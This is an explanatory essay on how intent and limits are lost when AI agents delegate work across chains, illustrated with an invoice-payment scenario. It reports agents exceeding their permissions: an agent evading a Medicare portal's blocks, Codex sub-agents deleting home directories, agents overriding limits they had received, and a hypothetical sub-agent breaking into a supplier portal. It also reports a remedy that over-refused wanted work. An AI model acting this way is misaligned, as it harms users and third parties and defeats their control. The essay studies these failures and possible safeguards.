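# Attributing intent across chains of AI agents that delegate to one another

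## How a user's request passes through a chain of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by running a large language model in a loop. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a working draft that engineers at Ericsson wrote for the internet's standards body, describes a loop in which the agent consults the model to plan, acts on an external tool or service, observes the result, and repeats. Besides producing text as an ordinary chatbot does, an agent can search a mailbox, edit a file or send a payment. It can also call another agent and give it part of the work.

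The person who makes a request is the originating user, and the agents it passes through form a delegation chain. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and instructs other agents to do the parts. A sub-agent is one that gets its instructions from another agent rather than from the user. An agent in the middle of a chain is both. A handoff is the point at which one agent passes work to another, and a brief is the text the first agent writes to instruct the second. If the last agent in the chain does harm that the user never mentioned, people will want to know whether the user intended it, allowed it, or should have foreseen it. The answers depend partly on the law and partly on what the user and agents wrote to one another and what information each agent had when it acted.

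For example, the owner of a small firm has overdue supplier invoices. She asks her assistant, agent A from company X, to get them ready and to pay nothing before she approves. A briefs agent B, from company Y, to check the invoices against the firm's records, and B briefs agent C, from company Z, to deal with the ones where something is missing. C can look things up on suppliers' websites and make payments from the firm's account. The owner's request contains a goal (invoices ready) and a limit (no payment yet). A limit is something the user forbade or reserved for her own approval. The distinction matters because a chain can satisfy one without the other.

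### Why an agent delegates at all

Agents delegate mostly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job exceeds it. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how the company, which makes the Claude models, handled this limit in a product that researches questions on the web. A lead agent writes a plan and saves it to a separate memory, because the system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then creates sub-agents, each with its own context window, which read widely and send back condensed findings. Running three to five sub-agents in parallel, each using several tools at once, cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%.

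Sub-agents can also run on a smaller and cheaper model than the lead agent. In an Anthropic system built on models that are now old, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the sub-agents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test. Using a smaller model saves money compared with running every agent on the larger one, but Anthropic's multi-agent systems still used about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat.

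Specialisation is another reason to delegate. A sub-agent can carry instructions and tools for one narrow job, and its developer can leave out tools the job does not need. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, for example, a sub-agent that reviews documents can be able to read files but not change them. Delegation can therefore be a safety measure too. If C had no way to make payments, one of the mishaps below could not happen.

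In the same kit, the model decides on its own when to create sub-agents and how many. Sub-agents can create more, so one prompt can produce a tree of agents. Developers can cap the tree's depth, the number of agents running at once and the total spending. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a larger case, in which a person assigns one task to an agent, the agent distributes it across thousands of sub-agents, and no human can easily reconstruct the decisions afterward.

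### What each agent sees

A sub-agent in Anthropic's kit normally starts with a fresh context. It has its own standing instructions and tools but none of the earlier conversation, and the parent agent passes it only the text of the brief. Anthropic therefore tells developers to include whatever the sub-agent will need, such as file paths, error messages and decisions. When the sub-agent finishes, the parent receives only its final message, not a record of what it read and did, and may summarise that message again before replying to the user.

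Suppose that both handoffs in the invoice chain work like this. The view from each position is then roughly as follows.

| Position | Has in view | Lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Her own request and A's final reply | Both briefs, and perhaps the knowledge that B and C exist |
| Agent A | The owner's words, limit included, and B's closing report | B's brief to C, and what C did |
| Agent B | A's brief and C's closing report | The owner's own words |
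| Agent C | B's brief, and whatever it finds in records and on websites | The owner's words and A's brief |
| Bank or supplier's website | A request from C's software | Possibly any sign of the owner |

The bottom row reflects *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, in which Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write that the chain may compress, transform or lose context at each hop, and that the sub-agent at the end may call a tool with a credential that identifies the running software but not the user. The bank can then confirm that the request is genuine but can't tell what the owner agreed to. Surapani and colleagues add that real delegation also branches and merges, so a straight line from A to C is a simplification.

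The outcome depends heavily on how well one agent briefs the next. Anthropic found that a sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Its early lead agents wrote briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", so one sub-agent explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The task boundaries are meant to divide the work, so a brief could include all four items and still omit that the owner wants to approve payments. Researchers have run experiments to measure how often agents omit such details.

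Starting a sub-agent with fresh context is a design choice, and other designs lose less of the conversation. Anthropic's kit also allows a fork, a sub-agent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the word "handoff" only for when a specialist agent takes over the conversation with the user. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide for developers, the specialist receives the entire history by default, unless the developer adds a filter to trim it. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with "agents as tools", where a manager agent stays in control, calls specialists for bounded jobs and keeps ownership of the reply. The invoice chain uses a manager. Both arrangements involve handoffs in the wider sense of the word, but an owner who talks only to A has no chance to repeat her limit directly to the specialist, as she could if the specialist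 took over the conversation.

### How agents from different companies find one another

Within a single company's product, someone designed the sub-agents or at least the system that creates them, but a chain that spans several companies may have no such designer. In a 2026 Berkeley Technology Law Journal blog post, Anita Srinivasan describes a chain in which agent A, from company X, hands off to B, from company Y, which calls C, from company Z. The coordinating agent picks the others while the job is running. Srinivasan argues that no human chose the combination and that a deployer may not even know which agents worked on its behalf.

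In April 2025, Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a set of common rules that lets agents from different makers delegate work to one another. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations support it. Each agent publishes an agent card, a small file at a fixed web address that lists who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to log in. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* explains that the calling agent reads this card to determine whether the other agent suits the task. The calling agent then sends a message, which contains whatever text, files or data it put there, and receives status reports and finally a result. In Ghumare's example, a planning agent delegates a route to a vendor's agent it has never worked with.

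Two features of the protocol matter for responsibility. First, the calling agent cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A can write the owner's limit into its message to B, but it cannot look inside B to check that the limit will hold, and it chose B based on a card that is B's own advertisement. (Ghumare advises developers that the sample requests on a card are closer to product copy than to documentation.) Second, the protocol lets an agent interrupt a task to ask for more input, but B would be asking A, and whether the question reaches the owner depends on A.

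Srinivasan's point that nobody chose the combination applies only to some of the ways agents find each other. Jimenez and colleagues describe a range of these. At one end, an application ships with sub-agents that its provider selected. Further along, an agent may look within a company's own network, contact a known business partner, or search among the members of a consortium. At the far end, it searches the open internet, and an agent it finds there may refer it to others, so the pool grows during the task. If A works from a list that company X drew up, then someone at X chose B. Combinations that no person picked arise only toward the far end. Even there, the owner chose A, and X chose to let A search. Those are real decisions, but general ones, and X made its decision before anyone knew about these invoices.

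### The people and companies behind the software

A developer is a company that builds a model or an agent, and a deployer is a company that puts it to use. One company can be both. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that agent makers largely get their models from outside. One agent can therefore have several companies behind it, and a chain of three agents may involve five or six.

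Third parties are people and organisations outside the chain who are affected by its actions. For the invoice chain, these include the bank, the honest suppliers and anyone who adds a false bill to the pile. Gabison and Xian give the example of a man who hires a company to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. The company's agents engage the agents of an air carrier and a drone service, with no human in the loop, and a drone malfunctions and drops the package on a woman below. She sues the man and all three companies, though nobody involved meant to harm her.

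The man, like the invoice owner, may have dealt with only one agent. Gabison and Xian note that a human overseer may communicate directly only with the head agent, while the head agent and the sub-agents start further exchanges among themselves. They still hold that the ultimate "principal", a legal term, is always a human.

### Legal terms

In law, an agent is a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US law that guides courts without binding them, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent consents. Authority is the power to act for the principal. It is actual when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done, and apparent when an outsider reasonably believes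 that the agent may act for the principal and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. Gabison and Xian doubt that present-day software can give the consent the definition requires, so it is unclear how far these terms apply to A, B and C.

The usual American reference on criminal intent is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal statutes. It distinguishes four mental states. A person acts purposely, or "intentionally", if she consciously aims to bring about a result. She acts knowingly if she is aware that the result is practically certain. She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if she fails to notice such a risk when she should have, provided that the failure is a gross departure from what a reasonable person would do. Negligence has a milder meaning in civil cases, where it is a failure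 to take reasonable care toward someone to whom one owes it.

The remaining terms concern who is legally liable for harm. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of that kind. An intervening act is a later act by someone else that may end the first person's legal responsibility for the result. Vicarious liability is liability for another's wrong because of one's relation to them, without fault of one's own. The standard example is an employer's liability for what employees do in the course of their work. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of intent or carelessness.

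### Three versions of the invoice job

In version one, the owner tells A to pay nothing before she approves, but that limit is lost by the time the job reaches C, whose instructions are only to clear the overdue invoices. C pays them all, including a false one that a fraudster sent in a real supplier's name.

In version two, C receives the limit unchanged and pays nothing. One invoice lacks a delivery record, which is in the supplier's online portal, and C has no login for the portal. C gets around the login and copies the record. Neither the owner nor any brief mentioned the portal, and nobody told C to stay out of it.

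*Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the site had blocked the agent and that it had found a way around the blocks. OpenAI said that its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend", and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The case involved one company's agent rather than a chain of three companies, but here too an innocent request was carried out by means that nobody had asked for.

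In version three, C breaks into the portal as before, but this time the owner set A no limits and said only "get it sorted, I don't need to know how". She half expected something like this, because she had a vague idea that the assistant sometimes gets records in ways their keepers would object to, but she did not ask about it and A did not tell her.

The owner expressly forbade the false payment, but the agent that made it never received the prohibition. Can the payment still count as her act, and if not, does it belong to the company whose agent left the prohibition out? In version two, the user neither forbade the break-in nor thought of it, so the question is how far a request for a result also covers the means of getting it. In version three, the owner would rather not know. Is she closer to having intended the break-in than an owner to whom it never occurred, even though a perfectly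 trusting owner could have typed the same words?

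## What an instruction loses and gains at each handoff

Besides the goal and the limits, a brief can include background that shows what the user meant. In the invoice example, it might mention that a fraudster tricked the firm last spring. Background matters because requests are vague. The owner's "ready" could mean checked against delivery records, queued at the bank or, at a stretch, paid. An agent that knew about the fraud would be less likely to take it to mean paid.

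An agent usually passes on the goal, since the next agent can't start without one. Limits and background are easier to lose because the work can go ahead without them. If C never sees the owner's instruction to wait, it can pay a stack of invoices quickly and accurately and see no sign that anything is wrong.

### What an agent cannot work out from its brief

A basic result of information theory, the data-processing inequality, bounds what C can know about the owner's wishes. Write $R$ for the owner's request, $M_1$ for A's brief to B, $M_2$ for B's brief to C, and $Y$ for what C does. If each agent learns about the request only through the brief it receives, then

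$$I(R;Y) \le I(R;M_2) \le I(R;M_1)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, rewriting a message can preserve what it carries about the request or lose some of it, but can't add any. A word-for-word copy preserves everything, so the inequality doesn't predict that a chain will lose the owner's limit. It only rules out that an agent further down can restore the limit from the brief once it has gone.

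Suppose half the owners who send A a request like this one want to approve payments first, and the other half want the bills paid at once. If B writes C the same brief in both cases, C will go against the wishes of half the owners whether it pays or waits. A more capable model in C's position would be no better at telling the two groups apart.

C might still behave better without knowing what the owner wants. It can hold off, because paying a false invoice usually does more harm than waiting a day. It also has general knowledge, such as that small firms tend to want a person to approve payments, but this helps only with typical owners. The inequality is therefore relevant to whether C could have known this owner's limit, but it doesn't settle whether C should have been cautious without knowing it.

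The bound no longer applies once C can learn about the request in another way. If A and B attach the owner's own message to their briefs, C has $R$ itself, so a careless summary may still mislead C but doesn't deprive it of any information. C could also ask the owner or consult a note about payment approvals in the firm's records.

*APPSCI-BENCH* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which tests how well models build agents for businesses, reports a clear case of this kind of loss. An orchestrator plans each build, and a coding sub-agent writes the program from the orchestrator's written instructions alone. The orchestrator had the name of the field that would hold attached files, "file_data", but in 29 of 292 builds it didn't pass the name on. In one of these, it wrote only that the document text would be somewhere in the input. The sub-agent's program looked under "content", "data" and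 "b64", which were sensible guesses but wrong, so it never read the contract it was supposed to review. On the contract-review task, where most of these losses occurred, the affected builds averaged 0.18, against 0.44 for the rest.

Vague instructions cause similar problems. In *OrchestraBench*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models a chain of arithmetic steps with one ambiguous instruction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the right final answer in 30% of runs. When they repeated the test on three models, the largest, Opus 4.8, was right in only 10%. Thirty runs per model are too few to rank the models reliably, but there is no sign that a stronger model can work out what the ambiguous instruction meant.

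### Limits that are still mentioned but no longer bind

A limit can also stay in the text but stop having any effect. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call it "constraint drift" when a safety limit loses practical force as it passes through memory, delegation, messages and tools. In one of their examples, an instruction not to delete anything outside one folder becomes an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. In their account, a limit has force only if it is available at the moment of action, attached to the authority under which the agent acts, and checkable against what the action would do, and if someone can later reconstruct how it applied. The paper mostly argues for storing limits as signed records outside the conversation, and it does not measure how limits weaken in handoffs.

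Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, ran such an experiment with invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or sharing a document outside the company. Each task had an unmet requirement, such as a security review, that had to be completed before the agent could act. A reviewer model read the full record and identified this requirement, which Sun and colleagues call a blocker. A separate model call wrote a handoff. An executor then chose an action based on the handoff and the goal, without seeing the full policy. The reviewer identified the blocker correctly in all 1,296 episodes of the main experiment, so any errors arose after the review.

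Sun and colleagues distinguish "semantic availability" (the information is still there) from "operational preservation" (it still controls what the next agent may do). In their opening example, the handoff mentions that approval is missing but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway.

When the handoff carried the blocker over directly, every blocker survived and no executor chose a forbidden action. When the handoff came from several rounds of summarising ("multihop compression"), 97.2% of blockers lost their force, and executors chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of episodes. A single model call simulated those rounds, so these results reflect repeated compression, not separate agents passing notes to each other. When the writer left the missing approval for someone further down the chain to sort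 out, fewer blockers lost their force (76.7%), but executors chose forbidden actions more often (60.8% of episodes). The share of blockers that lose their force is therefore a poor guide to how often the next agent will choose a forbidden action.

In a further test, Sun and colleagues replayed 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, through each of two executor set-ups. Executors chose the forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full blocker cut that to 0% and raised the share of executors that recognised the blocker from 6.2% to 99.2%. A full blocker had four parts: an order to stop, the condition still to be met, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. The order to stop mattered most. In a related test with fresh handoffs, adding it alone cut forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while naming only the unmet condition left them at 73.4%. For the invoice chain, a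 brief that reads "the owner has not approved payment yet" might protect her much less than one that reads "do not pay".

The 85.2% needs careful interpretation. The executors were told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to act on mere caveats, so the figure roughly reflects what obedient agents do with a bad brief. When Sun and colleagues instead told the executors to check for visible authorisation, forbidden actions fell to 1.6% with the same damaged handoffs. This is good evidence that a recipient can act safely on a brief that has lost its limits if it is told to check.

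Limits may lose force faster than goals even before anyone writes a brief. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models a mix of requirements and prohibitions and tracked their compliance over a long conversation. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn and 33% at the sixteenth, but included a required incident number every time. Two of the other three models with comparable data showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout. These were formatting rules in one long conversation with no handoffs, so extending the result to payment limits in a chain is a guess. But if A has a long exchange with the owner before it briefs B, A may already be less likely to follow her "pay nothing" than her "get them ready".

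### Hierarchies and unauthorised actions

In a larger experiment, *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organising agents on 600 ordinary office tasks, with no attacker or malicious agent. Each task combines work the user wants done with about three actions the user has reserved, and the agents have tools for both. One task closely resembles the invoice job. The user wants pending supplier payments validated and a batch prepared, with nothing issued before she approves, and the agents' tools include one that issues payments.

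Xu and colleagues start from the principle that delegation may copy or narrow the authority a user has granted but may not create it, widen it or bring it into effect early. They call it "authorization drift" when a limit on that authority is weaker or missing in what an agent receives before it acts. Treating a condition as already met counts as weakening it.

The tests covered a single agent, networks of peers that pass work among themselves without a supervisor, and hierarchies in which supervisors split the work and only the agents at the bottom use the tools. The results are averages over five models.

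| Arrangement | Agents using tools | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer network | 2 to 8 | 85.7–87.0% | 0.6–0.8% |
| Hierarchy, one level | 2 | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 4 | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 8 | 98.6% | 19.8% |

No model working alone exceeded 1%. Hierarchies completed more of the work, which is why people build them, but adding a third level raised completion by half a percentage point and unauthorised action by about eight points.

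In those last three rows, the deeper hierarchies also have more agents, more handoffs and more tool calls, and Xu and colleagues attribute the rise to the combination, not to depth alone. The number of agents by itself seems unlikely to be the cause, since eight peers did no worse than two. Xu and colleagues think the important factor is which agent receives the user's words. A peer that receives the request can act on it directly, whereas in a hierarchy at least one layer of restatement separates the request from every agent that can use a tool.

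More than 70% of the recorded losses happened at the first handoff, in both shallow and deep hierarchies, and losses did not become steadily more common with depth. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra levels mostly give agents more chances to act without a limit that has already been lost.

Their own figures only partly fit that explanation. In the three-level hierarchy built on Qwen3.7 Plus, agents carried out a reserved action in 33.5% of tasks, but the limit was weaker or missing in only 1.3%. A language model judged whether the limit had been weakened or lost. In a check against human raters, it caught 83% of the losses they had found, so missed cases can't account for the gap. In most of those runs, apparently, the agent received the limit and went ahead regardless. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest model in the test, the three-level hierarchy lost the limit in 50.5% of tasks but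 took an unauthorised action in only 1.0%. Overriding a limit is different from never having received it, but the headline rise from 2.7% to 19.8% combines both cases.

### Checking the request or passing permissions down

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies, Source and Chain. In Source, a separate agent reads the user's original request and writes a rule for every tool. Each rule allows the tool's use now, allows it after approval, or forbids it. The system keeps these rules outside the chain and checks each tool call against them before the call takes effect. In Chain, the rules travel down the chain with the work, and each agent may tighten them for the next but not loosen them.

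Source reduced unauthorised actions with every set of models tested and lowered completion by 1.6 points overall. Chain eliminated unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the work required, and completion fell by up to 36.3 points. The delegating agents could not anticipate what the agents below them would need, and they tightened the rules far beyond what the user had asked for.

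The data-processing inequality explains this. Source gives the final check separate access to the request, so a bad brief can't corrupt the check. Chain passes the rules through the same handoffs that lose the limits. Because agents can only tighten the rules, permissions get lost along the way, and the system fails by refusing work the user wanted. An owner might well prefer a refusal to a false payment, but probably not if the system refused half of her invoices.

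There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on Source. First, the main runs had no user to consult, so the system automatically approved every call that the check held back for confirmation. A real owner could have refused some of them. Second, the agents all ran inside one test program, whereas the invoice chain spans three companies. Company Z would have to let a check based on the owner's message govern its agent's payments, and the three companies would have to agree on who runs the check.

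### What agents add

Agents also write things into a brief that the user never mentioned. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models to look up facts such as the year a book came out. A model either searched the web itself or acted as an orchestrator and briefed a sub-agent to search. Orchestrators often added details that looked helpful, such as the author's name or whether the title was a novel or a film. For books published well before the end of its training data, GPT-5 was right about the type of work in 93% of the briefs where it named one. For books from 2026, which it could not have known about, it was right in 6%.

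One of those books was a novel called *The Night We Met*. GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of Lord Huron's song with the same title, and the sub-agent answered 2015, which was correct for the song. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked for the most notable film of that title. The actual book appeared three times in the sub-agent's search results, but the sub-agent guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as the final answer.

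Delegation often lowered accuracy. When the orchestrator had to delegate, it did worse than a single agent in 21 of 32 combinations of model, subject and period, better in 10 and the same in one. On older facts the two arrangements tied, with average accuracy of 0.77. On recent facts the single agent scored 0.75 and the delegating one 0.66. Qwen's model, however, did better with compulsory delegation in six of its eight conditions. Details added to the brief also sometimes helped. For example, naming the author of a book called *Sebring* led the sub-agent to the right book. A rule against adding anything would therefore exclude helpful details too, and one can't tell from the brief alone which additions are knowledge and which are invention.

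Information also gets lost on the way back up. In the same experiments, websites sometimes refused a sub-agent access, and the orchestrator received only a final answer that didn't mention the problem. On items where this happened, single agents still answered about 73% correctly, compared with 54% when delegation was compulsory. Stojanovska and colleagues then told sub-agents to report the pages they couldn't open. On questions about economic growth in 2025, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 0.35 to 0.44, still far below the 0.89 it reached alone, while the accuracy of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS fell. In the invoice chain, this matters because the owner talks only to A. If C reports that the invoices have been "dealt with" and B repeats it, A may tell her in good faith that they are ready for her approval.

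### The Codex deletions of July 2026

A widely reported set of accidents involved Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running the GPT-5.6 model. In the case Xu and colleagues use to introduce their benchmark, a user asked Codex to clean up one project folder, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory, where a computer keeps a person's own files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* has a similar account from the developer Joey Kudish, who said the model finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not asked for. A sub-agent received a wrong or incomplete file path and started deleting files from his home directory, but he had backups.

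If Kudish is right, the error was in the brief, and the sub-agent deleted what it had been told to delete. But OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), said the deletions most commonly happened when users had switched on full access and were running Codex without its protective sandbox. He said the model tried to redefine the setting that points to the home directory, so that it could create a temporary folder, and deleted the real directory by mistake. An agent working alone could make that error too. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI called such cases extremely rare but accepted that they should not happen even in the unprotected mode. Both explanations may be true of different incidents. The deletions are an example of a sub-agent doing serious harm on an innocent request, but they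 are weaker evidence that the cause was a limit lost in the handoff.

They also show that an agent may be able to do far more than the user asked for. A user who switches on full access makes it possible for Codex to delete everything, even though the user only asked it to tidy one folder. Similarly, C can make payments from the firm's account whether or not the owner wants any made.

Xu and colleagues also cite the safety document that OpenAI published with the model about two weeks before the deletions. In it, OpenAI warned that GPT-5.6 Sol could go beyond what users intended because it was too eager to finish and tended to treat an action as permitted unless someone had clearly forbidden it. An agent with that tendency would treat an action as permitted if the brief left out the limit forbidding it.

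### Whether stronger models or better briefs prevent the loss

Some of the evidence is encouraging. In the agent-building tests by Srivastava and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name in 18 relevant builds each, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost it in four and the weakest model in eight. The rates that Sun and colleagues measured also differ a great deal between models. Across all their conditions, blockers lost their force in 70.4% of episodes with one configuration of DeepSeek V4 Pro and in only 2.9% with GPT-5.4 when it answered without extended reasoning. (With extended reasoning, GPT-5.4's figure was 17.6%, so more thinking did not obviously help.)

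The hierarchies that Xu and colleagues tested show why relying on this is risky. GPT-5.6 Sol lost the user's limit more often than any other model, in 44.7% of tasks on average, compared with 1.2% for the much smaller GPT-5.4 Nano. Almost all of Sol's losses came at the first handoff, where the lead agent restates the job. All-Sol teams did little harm because the workers held back from reserved actions anyway. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the lead but used Nano for the agents below it, unauthorised actions in the hierarchies rose from 1.0% to 24.9%. Anthropic's research system also pairs a strong lead with cheaper workers. A company that runs such a mixed team but tests its lead model alone, or in a team of identical models, could easily miss the problem.

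Better briefs look like the more dependable fix. Sun and colleagues found that a compressed handoff with a fixed place for each part of the blocker still weakened 27.8% of blockers but led to no forbidden actions. Srivastava and colleagues expect that giving the sub-agent the specification as a file would remove the loss they measured, because the field name could no longer be lost in paraphrase. Both methods amount to copying the important words instead of trusting each agent to restate them. But someone must first recognise which words are important. That is easy enough with "pay nothing before I approve", but much harder with background such as last spring's fraud, which the owner may never have thought to mention.

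### Where the owner's limit could have gone

In version one of the invoice job, C is told to clear the overdue invoices and pays them all, including the false one. By then the limit is missing from the instruction, and "get them ready" has become "clear", which in bookkeeping often means "pay". Either change alone might have been harmless. An agent told to get invoices ready has little reason to pay them, and an agent told to clear them but pay nothing would have to ask what that meant.

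The experiments suggest where the limit was probably lost. If the chain behaves like the hierarchies in MasDrift, it was most likely lost at the first handoff, where company X's agent restates the owner's request for company Y's agent. B would then have had nothing to pass on. But A may have passed the limit on, and B may have reduced it to a remark that the owner likes to look things over, then dropped the remark as unimportant. The two briefs would show which happened. If C's brief had included the limit and C had paid anyway, as agents apparently did in many of the Qwen runs, the fault would be C's.

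In version one, C could not have learned from its brief that this owner wanted to approve payments. It could have checked whether anyone had authorised the payments, as the executors in Sun and colleagues' experiment did once instructed to. A Source-type check against the owner's own message should have held the payments for her approval, even if both briefs were just as bad.

The inequality also limits what anyone can infer about the owner's wishes from what C did. C could receive the same brief and make the same payments whether the owner told A to pay everything at once or to pay nothing. In that case, the bank's record of a payment is no evidence of which instruction she gave. The evidence is in her original message, which neither the bank nor C has seen.

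## What it means to intend an act that others carry out

The owner's original message shows what she asked for, but it doesn't settle what she intended. People who blame a user for something an agent did often mean that she intended it. Philosophers have several accounts of what it takes to intend an act, developed mostly for one person acting alone, and the accounts give different answers when someone else carries out the act.

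Much of the modern discussion starts with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which introduces the subject under three heads: intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. The owner intends to pay her suppliers on Friday, which is an intention for the future. She types her message to A intentionally, and she does so with the intention of getting the invoices ready. Delegation mostly raises problems about the last of these. Nobody doubts that the owner typed on purpose, so the dispute is over whether what C did was part of what she was aiming at.

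### Acts under a description

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* retells Anscombe's best-known example, in which a man moves his arm up and down to operate a pump. He is pumping poisoned water into a house to kill the people inside, because he wants to bring about world peace. Moving his arm, operating the pump, pumping the water and poisoning the people are all descriptions of the same activity, and he acts intentionally only under the descriptions he recognises. If he were asked why he was pumping water and sincerely replied that he hadn't known he was, he would still be pumping it, but not intentionally.

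The American philosopher Donald Davidson used a similar case, in which someone flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is something the person did, though not intentionally. It is doubtful that the owner in version one likewise paid a fraudster unintentionally when she sent her message, because C, unlike a light switch, chose which invoices to pay. C meant to pay a particular invoice, which was false, but didn't mean to pay a false invoice.

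Anscombe also considered a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting any reports on it. He knows what is being built because he is directing it. Anscombe called this practical knowledge, and the philosopher Eylem Özaltun argues that she meant knowledge of what actually happens. The director gets this knowledge by deciding every step in the right order. The invoice owner decided almost none of the steps, so she has very little of it.

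When workers depart from an order, the mistake is in what they did, not in the order. Thompson (1998) explains this with a shopping list in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book. A shopper whose basket doesn't match the list changes the basket, while a detective recording what the shopper buys has to correct his own list if it doesn't match. "Pay nothing before I approve" works like the shopper's list. C's payment doesn't match it, but that is no evidence that the owner's intention had changed.

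### Plans, means and side effects

The philosopher Michael Bratman treats an intention as a kind of plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), a plan in his theory commits a person to act, resists reconsideration, and has to be consistent with her other plans and her beliefs. It is also partial, so she can decide on a holiday in Daytona Beach and choose a hotel later. If she intends an end and believes some means is necessary, coherence requires her to intend the means or give up the end.

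She can be coherent without intending the side effects. Suppose a man is paid to pump water into a house, learns that the water is poisoned, and carries on for the money. He doesn't intend the deaths, which don't help him earn his wages. But Bratman and others hold that he poisons the people intentionally, because he knew about the poison and kept pumping. On this view, a person can do something intentionally without intending it. Anscombe thought the difference between means and side effects mattered a great deal in ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, she held that choosing to kill innocent people as a means is always murder, and distinguished this from doing something else that one knows is statistically certain to kill some.

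People use "intent" for wishes, hopes, instructions, consent and foresight, but none of these is intention. The owner may wish that a difficult supplier would go out of business without planning to bring it about. A person who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) observe in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* that it would be strange to say he intends to. An instruction is text that may express an intention badly or not at all, as when the owner sends A an invented job to test it. Consent leaves the choice to someone else, so the owner can let A read her calendar without intending that it does. Foresight is only expectation, so she may be sure that A will make some spelling mistakes and yet not intend them.

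### The right result by the wrong route

A person can bring about an outcome because she wants it, yet not do so intentionally. In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope and realises that he could rid himself of the weight and danger by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish caused the fall, but he never chose to let go. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In another of Davidson's cases, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

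Handoffs can produce a case like the one with the pigs. In one such case, a different owner wants every bill paid today and tells A so. A misreports this to B as "get them ready", B misreports that to C as "clear them", and C pays. The two errors cancel, so the owner gets what she asked for. Did she pay the bills intentionally?

A common answer to the case of the pigs is that a person brings about an outcome intentionally only if it happens roughly as they planned. This works for the gunman, whose plan involved a bullet. It helps little with the owner, who planned only for the agents to handle this stage. Delegating means leaving this part of the plan unspecified, so two errors that cancel out fit the plan about as well as a faithful relay does.

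Other philosophers require that the wish keep guiding the behaviour, or that the behaviour respond to what needs doing. The climber's fingers would have opened in the same way if the rope had been stickier. Applied to a chain, this condition requires that C would have acted differently if the owner had asked for something different. If B writes C the same brief whatever she asks, her wishes aren't guiding what C does. This seems the more useful condition for delegation, though it can be harsh. Under it, the owner in the example didn't pay her bills intentionally, even though she asked for the payments and her request led to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no agreed solution, and some philosophers doubt there is one.

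### The argument that remote acts are not the user's

The simplest defence of the owner is a short argument.

1. A person intends an act only if she represents it, that is, has it in mind as an end or as a means.
2. The owner never had C's act in mind.
3. So the owner did not intend C's act.

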